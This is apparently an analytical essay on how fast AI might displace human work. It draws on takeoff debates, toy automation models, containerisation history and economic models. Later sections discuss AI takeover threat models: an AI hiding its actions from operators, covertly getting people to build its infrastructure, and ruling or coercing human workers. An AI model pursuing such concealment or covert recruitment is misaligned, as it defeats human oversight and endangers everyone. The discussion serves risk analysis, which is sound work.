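1,000,000 × 1.001^10,000 ≈ 22 billion

A change of 0.2% in the design separates the two results. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI will behave similarly, so mediocre self-improvement might precede the powerful kind by a month or an hour.

He gives two other reasons why smooth progress could have abrupt effects. The first is that an AI that could hide only 95% of its actions from its operators would have a good reason to do nothing, since they would catch it, while one that could hide all of them might act. The second is that laws limit how much a more capable AI can change the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when trials and approval take up the rest of the time, and an AI that can build houses won't double the economy where building them is illegal. He therefore expects growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI can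 get around the officials, and he expects that AI to kill everyone.

His commercial examples are weaker than they look. Bitcoin is valuable largely because so many people use it, which alone would have made an almost identical rival worth little. A prescription checker that catches 90% of the errors the best one catches is still worth buying. The reactor is a better comparison, but only if AI research feeds back on itself strongly enough. The point about law is strong, and radiology supports it, but it counts against sudden displacement. A rule that keeps machines out of a job protects the worker until someone repeals it or a machine can defy it, and in the latter case people would lose control before they lost their jobs.

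The later discussion turned to whether history is a useful guide. Rohin Shah would start from a probability of about 5%, roughly the share of technologies that cause such jumps, and saw nothing special about AI that should move him far from that. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, thought past technologies such as steam engines and telescopes were irrelevant because general intelligence had already taken over the world once, with humans. Someone who walks into a bookshop, he wrote, should not worry that most shops don't sell books. Shah replied that he did not see why general AI would be anything but a larger-scale version of present AI. Developers have since made a lot of progress by scaling and refining similar methods, which supports Shah's view of how ability grows but is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do the research.

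Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. As Christiano forecast, investors have put enormous sums into AI while it is still imperfect. But the four-year doubling has not begun, and there may not be much time left for it. If AI takes over its own research within the next few years, growth would then have to stay merely very fast for several years to meet Christiano's test.

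### Which thresholds people can smooth out

AI Impacts considered three related arguments for a jump and found all of them weak, though it called the question open.

The value of an ability may leap even if the ability itself improves smoothly, as when a boat first becomes good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts answers this argument with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would hardly jump, even if bullet speed did. AI Impacts does not know how well this theory is supported, but nuclear weapons roughly fit it, since they were a huge leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

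The theory holds only if manufacturers see the threshold coming. It is also about value for money. That is the right measure for displacement, because employers compare costs, but not for takeover. A country with the world's only nuclear weapons would threaten its enemies even if it had paid a fortune for them.

Another argument is that human-level skill is itself a threshold. In a world that humans run, going from slightly worse than a human to slightly better might be enormously valuable. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill, and that machines overtake them at different tasks at different times. It makes an exception for cases where someone must hire either the person or the machine. Many employers are in that position. A small pharmacy, for example, needs someone at the counter all day or not at all, so it can't employ a person for a tenth of the time.

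The argument from uneven skills, like the whole-task argument, assumes that a machine must reach a minimum level on every ability before it can replace a person. By then, it will be far above human level on several. Self-driving cars might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to sell, so cycling could suddenly become safer. AI Impacts answers that machines usually don't have to replace a person all at once. For example, drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't suddenly improve navigation.

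AI's abilities are now very uneven. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, half the time, some software tasks that take people years, provided the tasks need few new ideas and the results are easy to check. It put the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. If people can fill the gaps, most of that superhuman programming ability will be used long before AI can do the rest of the work.

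But AI Impacts concedes that people can't take advantage of every strength a machine has. If a computer reacts very quickly but can't drive safely, a human driver who still does the steering can't benefit from its speed. Suppose a job has ten functions that each take a person an hour, and a machine can do each of them 100 times faster. When the machine does nine of them, the job takes about 65 minutes instead of ten hours, which is nine times faster. When it does the tenth as well, the job takes six minutes, which is eleven times faster again.

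Scale is limited in the same way. A firm can copy a program a million times, but if each copy needs a person for the tenth function, the firm can use only as many copies as its people can serve. Gap-filling therefore smooths out improvements in quality much better than improvements in speed or scale. The difference between six minutes and 65 would not matter to most pharmacy customers, but it could decide who wins a war or a race between laboratories.

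### Ten functions over ten years

A made-up example shows how steady progress in functions can lead to a rush of changes in jobs. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Every job has ten functions, and machines become able to do each function at a random date in the next ten years. All dates are equally likely and none depends on any other. After nine years, machines can do 90% of functions. But they can do a whole job only if all ten of its functions are among them, and the share of such jobs is

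0.9^10 ≈ 35%

The other 65% of jobs follow in the tenth year. Half of all jobs become wholly automatable in the last eight months.

If machines instead become able to do all ten functions of a job on the same date, and the dates for different jobs are still spread evenly over the decade, the average ability of machines grows exactly as before, but 10% of jobs become fully automatable each year.

| Years passed | Functions machines can do | Whole jobs, if each function has its own date | Whole jobs, if a job's functions arrive together |
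|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 7 | 70% | 3% | 70% |
| 8 | 80% | 11% | 80% |
| 9 | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AI can't take over a whole job until it masters the job's slowest function. When AI masters functions separately, nearly every job includes one that it masters only near the end, so most jobs remain until then. If AI mastered 10% more functions each year and almost no occupations disappeared, that would therefore not show that occupations will disappear gradually.

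General training improves many abilities together. In the example, this makes displacement less abrupt if the abilities that arrive together belong to the same job, and more abrupt if they belong to different jobs. Suppose all jobs had the same ten functions, and whenever machines learned a function in one job, they learned it in all the others on the same day. No job could be fully automated until machines learned the last function, and then all of them could be. Reliability could be a function of this kind, since nearly every employer needs it and the same few foundation models would supply it.

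Whether workers would notice a rush depends on what happens to the leftover functions. After nine years, with separate dates, 65% of jobs still need a person, most of them for a single function. If each of these people has to be on the premises, 65% of the workforce still has a job, but with very little to do. If firms can pool the leftovers, one worker can do the last function for ten pharmacies. Employers then need only a tenth of the original staff, because only a tenth of the human work remains, and the workforce shrinks steadily by a tenth of its original size each year. Firms can pool some functions, such as answering phone calls from anxious patients, but not others, such as unlocking the door in the morning.

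The example leaves out a great deal. It counts a job as displaced once machines can do it, even though they might still cost more than the worker, and costs fall at different speeds in different places. Laws can keep people in jobs for years and then open many jobs to automation at once when they change. People also take on new tasks as they lose old ones, including supervising machines. Firms may wait and then automate several functions together, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model, and total output can jump at the end for the same reason as in the 1/(1 − s) formula. The example also assumes that every function stays necessary until a machine can do it.

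*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that AI improves steadily across many tasks, based on more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers of how well AI did over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by autumn 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 they will complete most text-based tasks to a just-acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time.

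This is good evidence against sudden jumps in ability, at least for tasks that language models can attempt at all. It is weaker evidence against sudden jumps in the ability to do whole jobs. Suppose a job consists of ten such tasks, and all of them must go right without anyone correcting the machine. If the machine succeeds at each task 60% of the time, it completes the whole job 0.6% of the time. At 70% per task, it completes the job 3% of the time, and at the 88% to 97% forecast for 2030, between 28% and 74% of the time. A seemingly modest uncertainty about tasks therefore leaves open whether the machine would usually fail at the job or usually complete it.

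### Davidson's estimate of the last stretch

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried in 2023 to estimate how long such a final period might last, measured from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The answer depends on how much more "effective compute" the second system needs and how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.

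Davidson's best guess was that the second system would need 10,000 times more effective compute than the first. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during that period, and perhaps a hundredfold. The increase would take almost six years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one. Growth would speed up because investors would put in more money and AI would do a growing share of the research.

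He gave these probabilities, on the assumption that AI reaches 100% some time before 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only | All cognitive tasks, if full automation needs far less computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

He also gave a probability of about 10% that the period would last less than three months, and called his figures unstable. The period is longer for AI research because he expected AI to reach 20% earlier in that field. Change in the model is continuous, but Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is also steep.

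One of Davidson's reasons bears directly on Ngo's argument. Automating a fifth of a job is hard because its tasks are entangled and firms have arranged the work around one person who knows the whole context. Firms normally reorganise their work to make partial automation possible, but this typically takes decades. If AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in three years, they won't have time. People can fill the gaps only after a firm has redesigned the work so that the gaps are separate tasks, and a firm that expects AI to do the whole job soon has little reason to pay for the redesign.

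He expected a longer period mainly because machines might have big advantages at some tasks and not at others. He roughly estimated that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work they did in 1700, mostly in farming, with methods that brought them nowhere near automating all of it. AI could likewise automate 20% of cognitive work with methods that can't automate the rest.

Davidson's later work concentrates on AI research itself. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, he suggested that once AI could do all the research, software progress might become ten times faster. He used an example to explain the condition for this to continue. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months, which make the AI efficient enough to run two copies. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish them in two months, and progress is accelerating. If it takes eight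 papers, they need four months, and progress is slowing. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Data on image recognition put software progress very slightly on the accelerating side, though he called that evidence noisy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with economic feedback included, as a task for future research.

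Davidson mentioned people as one of the things that might prevent a tenfold speed-up. If humans still have to approve decisions about safety or law, a laboratory full of AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster will spend much of its time waiting for them. AI Impacts made the same point about speed, but Davidson hoped for this delay.

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) describes several transitions instead of one. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting a better chip design into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. Software research is also less varied than chip-making and needs no physical work, so AI should take it over most abruptly. Forethought describes the note as rough and estimates that the change from human-driven to AI-driven progress could take anywhere from months to decades.

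The dates in the 2023 model were much too late. They rested on Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Cotra. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that forecast's premises impressively accurate but its conclusion about twenty years too late. In 2025, another forecaster put newer data into Davidson's model. Effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year instead of the 2.5-fold Davidson had used. AI could also already do some research, which implied that full automation needed far less computing than he had thought. These updates moved the date of full automation from around 2040 to around 2030. Davidson's own figures imply that the final period is shorter if full automation needs less computing, so the right-hand column of the table now looks more realistic than the left.

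Davidson distinguished what AI could do from what people would let it do. He expected that if AI reliably did what people wanted, its use would take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because of ordinary delays, resistance from workers, and caution about handing over decisions. He thought Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the economy gives little warning, was unlikely, and put about 15% on AI adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before some AI could disempower humanity. But he expected this gradual spread only while people decided where to use AI. If AI systems whose aims differed from people's recognised that together they could take power, and tried to, their effect on the world could grow faster than their abilities had.

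## Removing human functions instead of copying them

The example in which machines learn ten functions over ten years assumes that a job needs all ten until the machines have learned them. Grace's self-cleaning oven is a counterexample. If enough of what people do is as dispensable as the thought that goes into scrubbing an oven, a system could displace people without ever becoming nearly as capable.

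### Why a function can stop mattering

Some functions exist only because people do the work. A pharmacy that never closes must staff each post for 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, without allowing for illness. With eight-hour shifts, they hand over to each other three times a day. Somebody also has to write the rota, run the payroll, keep up morale and notice when the night pharmacist is too tired to count pills accurately. Once the assistants are gone, nobody has to supervise them, which removes one of the pharmacy's ten functions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that employers of people must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while few such rules apply to AI.

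Machines also need upkeep. An AI model that forgets each session when it ends needs written notes for the next one, which serve as a handover. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper needed a set of procedures to stop it from selling things at a loss. An employer saves only the difference between the upkeep of the people and the upkeep of the machines, which may be small in some jobs.

Other functions disappear when people redesign the task or its surroundings. Electronic prescriptions, for example, removed the need to type up handwritten ones. This would have worked even if no machine could learn to read the handwriting, and patients lose nothing.

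Patients lose out when a removed function provided something they wanted and the new process doesn't. For example, a warehouse that posts medicine has nobody to show a nervous patient how to use an inhaler. An owner who needs customers can impose only as many of these losses as they will tolerate. That limit would weaken if the process stopped depending on human customers.

### The shipping container

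Dock work shows how far redesign can go. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2013) write in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* that, before containers, the method of loading general cargo had hardly changed since the Phoenicians. Gangs of men moved barrels, sacks and wooden crates on and off ships piece by piece, and a ship often spent two-thirds of its productive time in port. A machine that copied a docker would have had to grip all these objects and pack them into an awkwardly shaped hold so that nothing shifted at sea, which would be impressive for a robot even now.

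Malcolm McLean, who ran a trucking business in North Carolina, avoided the problem by putting the cargo in large metal boxes and moving the boxes. In April 1956 his converted tanker, the Ideal X, carried 58 of them from Port Newark to Houston. The first crane built to handle the boxes started work in January 1959. It could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times the average for a gang of dockers. Containers eliminated as many as a dozen separate handlings between the producer and the customer. Somebody still has to pack the box, but they can do it once, at the factory.

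Britain received its first container ships in 1966. *Off the Waterfront* (El-Sahli and Upward, 2017) reports that within ten years, containers carried 80% of the British trade that could go in them. Between 1961 and 2001, the number of dockers fell by more than 90%. London's docks, which had been among the largest in the world, were hard for big ships to reach and had poor road and rail links, and nearly all closed. The port districts of East London lost about 150,000 jobs between 1966 and 1976, around a fifth of all jobs there.

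Dockers' work disappeared much faster than their pay. Bridgman (2021) reports in *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* that the tonnage handled per hour of labour in the port of New York and New Jersey rose by 136% between 1966 and 1975, so each ton took 58% less labour. Yet the total cost of labour per ton, adjusted for inflation, fell by only 14%, because the union had won its members a guarantee of at least 1,400 hours' pay a year. In Britain, a 1972 agreement protected dockers from compulsory redundancy until the government abolished the National Dock Labour Scheme in 1989. Employers made more than 7,200 dockers redundant over the next three years. El-Sahli and Upward found that even then, dockers did no worse than similar workers from other unskilled occupations.

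The container crane is a very narrow tool. It has almost none of a docker's abilities and is useless with a loose barrel, but it ended dock work as a mass occupation. Anyone tracking how many of a docker's functions machines could perform would have had little warning. Many transport analysts thought containers would fill a niche, and employers and the union on the American Pacific coast did not discuss containers at all when they negotiated over work rules in 1960.

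This is good evidence for premises 6 and 7 of the removal argument, that many functions are dispensable and that whoever is in charge can design them out. But people had to reorganise shipping around the crane by agreeing on standard boxes, building new ships, deepening ports and adapting trucks and trains, which took a wide range of abilities. A narrow tool can displace people from a whole task if someone with broader abilities rearranges the world to suit it. A narrow AI system without such help would have to do the rearranging itself, and a system that could do that would not be narrow.

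The change can also be seen as either sudden or gradual. It took ten years, which is very quick for an occupation that had lasted since antiquity, but American firms had already spent ten years working out by trial and error what the system needed.

### Work that growth needs and work that it does not

Redesign removed one occupation from the docks. Restrepo considers how much of all human work a growing economy needs. His model, which earlier supplied the sum of computing power and human labour, begins with each separate kind of work:

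amount of work done = human labour + (computing power used / α)

α is the computing power needed to replace one person at that kind of work. The economy combines all kinds of work into output, and doubling the amount of every kind doubles output.

His two main assumptions are AGI and endlessly growing computing power. In this equation, AGI means that α eventually settles at a finite number for every kind of work, including physical work, which computers do by controlling machinery, and social work such as therapy. He also assumes competitive markets, which put every worker and computer where they add most to output and pay them what they add.

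Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if endless growth in output would either require people or machines to do ever more of it or make an extra hour of it ever more valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order. He calls work supplementary if output can grow forever while the amount of that work stays the same and the value of an extra hour never exceeds some fixed amount. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

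A made-up example shows why computers would go to the bottlenecks. Suppose a unit of computing power adds $1 to output in its most productive use, and a machine needs 50 units to do an hour of either repairing power stations or waiting at tables. Computers therefore cost $50 an hour in both jobs. At first people do all the repairs. As the rest of the economy grows and the number of human repairers does not, the value of an extra hour of repair rises to $30, $40 and then $60. Once it passes $50, firms add computers until an extra hour is worth $50 again. The human repairers can stay, but from then on they will earn $50 an hour, because each hour they work saves $50 of computing.

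An extra hour of waiting tables might never be worth more than $30 to diners. A restaurant that used a machine would spend $50 on computing power for $30 of service, so the job pays too little to be worth automating and people keep it.

In both jobs, the wage stays above zero and below a ceiling set by the cost of the computers. Output grows with computing power and has no such ceiling, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

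Restrepo's figures suggest how this might happen. Estimates of the human brain's computing power run from 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains come to roughly 10^25 to 10^28. The world's computers could perform about 10^21 in early 2023, and one estimate of the long-run limit is 10^54. If capacity doubled every year from 2023, computers would match the brains after 13 to 23 years. At that point labour could receive at most half of all income, and less than seven years later it could receive at most 1%. Raw operations are a crude measure of what brains or computers can do, and real capacity will not double on schedule. But the calculation shows that labour's maximum share could fall this quickly without any sudden jump in computing capacity.

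In the model, wages can also drop suddenly. If computing power limits automation, firms automate one kind of work after another as they can afford to, and wages move smoothly. But if computers are plentiful and the limit is that nobody knows how to automate some task, firms will adopt a new method as soon as somebody finds it. Workers who lose one task can move to others that their skills allow. Once the last of those is automated, their pay falls at once from a wage that reflected how scarce their skill was to the cost of the computers that replace them.

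In Jones and Tonetti's formula, no work is supplementary in Restrepo's strict sense, because the value of an extra hour of any task keeps rising as everything else becomes abundant. Live music may be like that. If rich people will pay more and more to hear a human pianist and won't accept a machine instead, then α is infinite for that work, the first assumption is false, and pianists' pay can rise along with the economy. Restrepo answers that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks who would insist on a person instead. This is persuasive for therapy, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so for a concert or a chess tournament, where the audience is paying partly to see a human perform.

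The model assumes that machines can do everything at some price, so it cannot show that a system with missing abilities could displace people. It does show that people could keep doing a lot of work that hardly affects the size of the economy. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

He also proves that total wages end up higher than before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The proof further assumes that the zone doesn't have to compete with the AI economy for some other scarce resource. Kulveit and colleagues worry about such competition. If AI systems can make more profitable use of land, energy and raw materials, they may outbid people for them, and necessities could become unaffordable in a very rich economy.

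### What competition might take away

In the restaurant example, diners still decide what waiting at tables is worth. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how evolution among competing artificial minds that could copy and alter themselves might gradually eliminate everything people care about, while still producing intelligent and complex forms of organisation.

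Bostrom starts from the fact that many human pleasures take time and energy. Play, humour, art and dancing may have survived partly because they display health and talent in ways that are hard to fake. Minds that could prove their abilities by direct inspection would not need such displays, and those that gave them up would have more resources for work and for copying themselves. After enough rounds of copying, nearly all minds would descend from the ones that gave them up. Bostrom thought consciousness might disappear too. A mind could replace more and more of its own thinking with cheaper specialised services, until no part of it had any experiences.

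Bostrom returned to the idea in chapter 11 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to that part of the book, summarises the claim that artificial minds may not be conscious in the long run if consciousness is not the most effective way to earn wages. Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014) quotes his description of the result as a "Disneyland with no children", a society of economic miracles with nobody there to benefit.

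This argument extends removal to the mind itself by treating consciousness as a dispensable function, but nobody knows whether it is dispensable. If consciousness comes with any sufficiently capable way of thinking, competition cannot remove it without removing the capability too. The reading guide also lists the possibility that happiness might survive because happy minds work harder. The whole process also requires unrestrained competition. Bostrom concluded in 2004 that the only remedy might be worldwide coordination to change which traits are advantageous.

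Hanson, who expects a future economy of copied human minds, is less alarmed. *Superintelligence 18* quotes him comparing people who reject such descendants to parents who disown a child, and advising them to study the descendants' lives in some detail first. This advice is reasonable for descendants who enjoy their lives, but it doesn't help with ones who have no experiences at all.

In *Ascended Economy?*, an essay on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander applies the worry about minds to companies. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor and the chief executive with programs and the workers with robots, each time for good commercial reasons.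 Later an automated fund owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. By then it is more efficient than ever but serves no human purpose.

Alexander acknowledges the obvious objection that companies exist because somebody wants what they sell. The first customers and investors must have been people, so even a long chain of companies should ultimately serve human wants. He can think of only a few ways this could stop being true, mostly by accident. A company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel might trade with each other indefinitely. Or each company in a long chain might serve the next one slightly badly. If each of a hundred links preserved 99% of the original purpose, only 37% would be left at the end. He does not claim to know whether a whole economy could drift like this.

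Kulveit and colleagues describe a more ordinary mechanism, which requires neither accidents nor power-seeking AI. About 60% of American output is paid to workers, and household spending accounts for about 70% of output. Firms make coffee for people largely because people earn money to pay for it, and people earn that money because firms need their labour. A firm that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages, but those wages were also part of the reason the economy served people. Similarly, states have provided schools and extended political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to do either.

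On this account, people as a whole can need a function even if everyone who removes it can manage without it. Anyone who refuses to remove it risks losing out to those who do. For example, British unions banned container ships from the new terminal at Tilbury from January 1968 to April 1970. Meanwhile, Felixstowe, a port outside the national labour scheme, installed new equipment and within a few years was handling more containers than any other port in the country.

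People would still have votes and property, however. The reading guide's author thinks humans would do quite well if they owned some capital and nobody stole it or tricked them out of it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from automation to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make votes and property less secure. How far this would go is hard to judge, since no society has yet managed without human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. People would have many chances to interrupt a process that takes decades.

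All three accounts describe slow processes. Bostrom's needs many generations of competing minds, though generations of software could be short. Alexander imagines his economy running for a few hundred years, and he does not expect it to happen, because he thinks a superintelligent AI would cause an upheaval before anyone could build an economy around it. Kulveit and colleagues explicitly present theirs as an alternative to sudden takeover. The accounts therefore give reasons to think that much of what people do could disappear, but not that it could disappear quickly.

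### Finding out what can go

A function may look dispensable only because its use is rare. Hanson's point about code that hardly ever runs applies here, since the owner of a process sees the daily cost of such a function and seldom sees the benefit. Suppose a pharmacy stops calling doctors about strange instructions, and that without these calls a serious mistake happens once in 50 working days on average. In a trial of 30 days, the chance that nothing goes wrong is

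0.98^30 ≈ 55%

In more than half of such trials, the calls would therefore seem a waste of time. To be 95% confident that a function matters less often than once in N days, the owner has to go about 3N days without needing it. That means 150 days for mistakes that happen once in 50 days, and 30 years for a disaster that happens once in ten years.

This limits how quickly anybody, however clever, can find out what is safe to remove, unless they can work it out in advance. Shipping firms could not do that with containers. An AI system might be better at it, and might also run more trials at once. A chain of 1,000 pharmacies gets as much experience in 11 days as a single pharmacy gets in 30 years. But this helps only with problems that affect branches separately. A national shortage of a medicine, or an attack on software that all the branches use, affects them together, and the chain then learns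 no more from 1,000 branches than it would from one.

Containers are also a favorable example, because people remember them for their success. Firms that removed a human function and went bankrupt are less well known, so the success of containers doesn't show how often this approach works.

However, a system can tolerate some failures as long as the savings exceed the losses. Suppose that checking for forged prescriptions costs a pharmacy $150 a day, and that without checks one forgery gets through every 50 days. Dropping the checks then saves $7,500 per forgery. That is worthwhile for the owner if each forgery costs them $2,000, but not if the courts raise that to $20,000. The harm to whoever takes the drugs affects the calculation only to the extent that the owner has to pay for it. An AI system that pursued its own goals, and that no court could reach, would leave that harm out of the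 calculation.

Organisations can also expose machines to dangers that would be unacceptable for people. No miner should accept a 1% chance of dying each day, so mines need ventilation, escape routes and rescue teams. If a robot that costs $50,000 has the same daily chance of being destroyed, the average loss is $500 a day. If it earns $2,000 a day, its owner may do without much of the safety equipment. An organisation with cheap, replaceable parts can therefore drop functions that a human organisation has to keep, and it can learn from failures that would have ruined the human one. This is the best reply to the problem of rare cases, but it does not cover failures that destroy the whole system, which spare robots cannot make up for.

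### Ten functions with three removed

The effect on timing depends on which functions go. With nothing removed, machines in the ten-year example can do 35% of whole jobs after nine years. If three of a job's ten functions are dispensable, and chance decides which three, machines need to master only seven:

0.9^7 ≈ 48%

The table compares this with a case in which firms remove from every job the three functions that machines would have learned last.

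| Years passed | Whole jobs, nothing removed | Three functions removed at random | The three slowest functions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 17% |
| 7 | 3% | 8% | 65% |
| 8 | 11% | 21% | 88% |
| 9 | 35% | 48% | 99% |

Removing functions at random changes surprisingly little. The date by which machines can do half of all jobs comes about three months earlier, and the share of jobs they become able to do in the final year falls from 65% to 52%. Removing the slowest functions brings the halfway date forward by almost three years, but the change is no more abrupt, because it is spread over the middle of the decade instead of concentrated at the end.

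Removing human functions causes sudden displacement only if the redesign arrives suddenly. Suppose nobody removes any functions for eight years, and then a new way of organising work makes the three slowest ones unnecessary in every job on the same day. The share of jobs that machines can do would jump from 11% to 88% without machines gaining any new abilities. No real redesign could reach every job in a day. Shipping containers took ten years to take over most of one country's suitable trade, after ten years of development elsewhere. A change involving only software and new procedures could spread much faster than one that requires deeper harbours.

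Firms have a strong incentive to remove whatever machines find hardest, as McLean did when he removed the need to fit loose cargo into a ship. But the hardest function is often what customers are paying for. A pharmacy can drop handwriting much more easily than judgement about doses. If firms can drop only the three functions that machines would have learned first, full automation comes no sooner, and machines can still do only 35% of jobs after nine years.

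## How much of human work a takeover would need

A redesigned pharmacy can do without handwriting and queues, but it still has to get medicine to paying customers. An AI system that took over the world would have no customers, so the functions it needed would depend on its goal. It would need the fewest to cripple a society, more to rule people who kept working, and by far the most to survive after everyone had died.

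Premise 5 of the whole-task argument is that AI could take over only by replacing people in most of the tasks that keep a society running. This is nearly true of what AI would need to survive, but it could do damage by replacing people in far fewer tasks.

### Breaking one link

The weak links that slow growth also make an economy easy to damage. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones imagines somebody misusing an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an AI might be useless at driving, nursing or running a shop, and it would add little to output until machines could do those things too. But the attacker would need only its skill at software engineering.

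The earlier ten-year example gives an idea of the gap. If machines master a job's ten functions at random dates over a decade, the average dates for the first and the last are

first: 10 × 1/11 ≈ 0.9 years

last: 10 × 10/11 ≈ 9.1 years

A firm needs people until AI can do the last of its functions. But if AI can sabotage any function it can do, and disrupting one function is enough to halt the work, the danger begins about eight years earlier. It could begin even sooner, because wrecking something is often easier than doing it well, or later, because defenders can use the same AI to find the flaws first.

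In a talk summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), Jones and Tonetti suggested that weak links could delay explosive growth and so give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and the existential risks of AI. That is reasonable for dangers that come from very fast growth or mass unemployment, but the delay would offer little protection against a danger that requires only one strong ability. Jones warned in May 2026 that harms can come quickly, and mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model and the automation of software engineering. Future Economist, a newsletter that covered one of his lectures, makes the same contrast between benefits that need the whole chain and harms that can come from limited use.

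Jones therefore thinks large spending on safety is easy to justify now. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5% of output a year. He notes that this calculation leaves out how well the spending would work.

However, an AI could do damage without gaining control. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* (2008), a blog post about future weapons and factories, asked whether Panama could have conquered the world if it had been the only nuclear power in 1945. Another reader answered that nobody would have attacked Panama, but that it probably had too few people and too few ways of delivering the bombs to take over everything. An AI that attacked the power grid might also shut down its own computers, and people would start repairing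 whatever it broke.

A narrow AI tool could do terrible damage, most plausibly if a person chose the target. It could contribute to a takeover if it removed people's ability to resist, but someone or something would still have to govern afterward.

### Ruling people who still do the work

Human rulers have never been able to do most of their subjects' work. A president who cannot repair a power line or deliver a baby can govern a country where other people do both. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks AI systems could plausibly also keep firm control of the world while depending on people for essential physical tasks.

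People who do the work machines cannot do may make displacement gradual, but they will also do that work for a ruler who pays, persuades or frightens them. An AI could get people to do its physical work in the same way, so it would not have to wait for good robots before taking over.

Cotra's post in Planned Obsolescence gives as an example the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI with its own aims gets people to supply the infrastructure it needs, perhaps without their knowing what it is for. Yudkowsky described a similar route in remarks that Mayer quoted on the forum LessWrong. He said that the fastest way for an AI with an internet connection to obtain physical infrastructure was probably "to get humans to do things", and that it would no longer need them once they had built it extremely small and versatile factories. Nobody has built such factories, but directing people over the internet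 requires no new technology, since employers already do it.

The AI would still have to be good at ruling, which involves several other tasks. A ruler has to know what its subjects are doing, distinguish honest reports from false ones, and notice plots. It has to keep enough of its promises for bribes to work, and it has to cope with people who are trying hard to fool it in ways nobody has tried before. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, which office staff talked into giving discounts, was too easy to manipulate for this role.

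An AI that took over could delegate some of the work of ruling. A human police chief could look for plots, for instance, but the AI would then have to judge whether the police chief was plotting. However much it delegated, it would need to judge people in unfamiliar situations, and that takes a general system. The whole-task argument is therefore right that no narrow tool could rule the world, but it is wrong about which tasks matter. A ruler has to be able to do what a government does, and a government can leave farming and plumbing to others.

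The obvious objection is that people would have leverage over an AI that depended on them. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. If enough of them stopped work, the power stations and chip factories would stop too. Production would depend on the people who did the last jobs that machines could not do, so they would have an exceptionally strong bargaining position.

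Many dictators have nevertheless ruled for decades over people who could have stopped feeding them. Workers have leverage as a group, but the punishment for refusing falls on whoever refuses first. Workers can also bargain only if they know whom they are working for and nobody else will do the job. The dockers at Tilbury could keep container ships out of their port, but they could not stop Felixstowe from taking the trade. People would also depend on the AI if it controlled their electricity, their wages or the distribution of food.

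The objection is weaker if the AI needs fewer people. Forty million is one in every 200 people alive, which is too many to recruit in secret and a great many to coerce. Ten thousand is one in 800,000. Cotra thinks that if the AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough.

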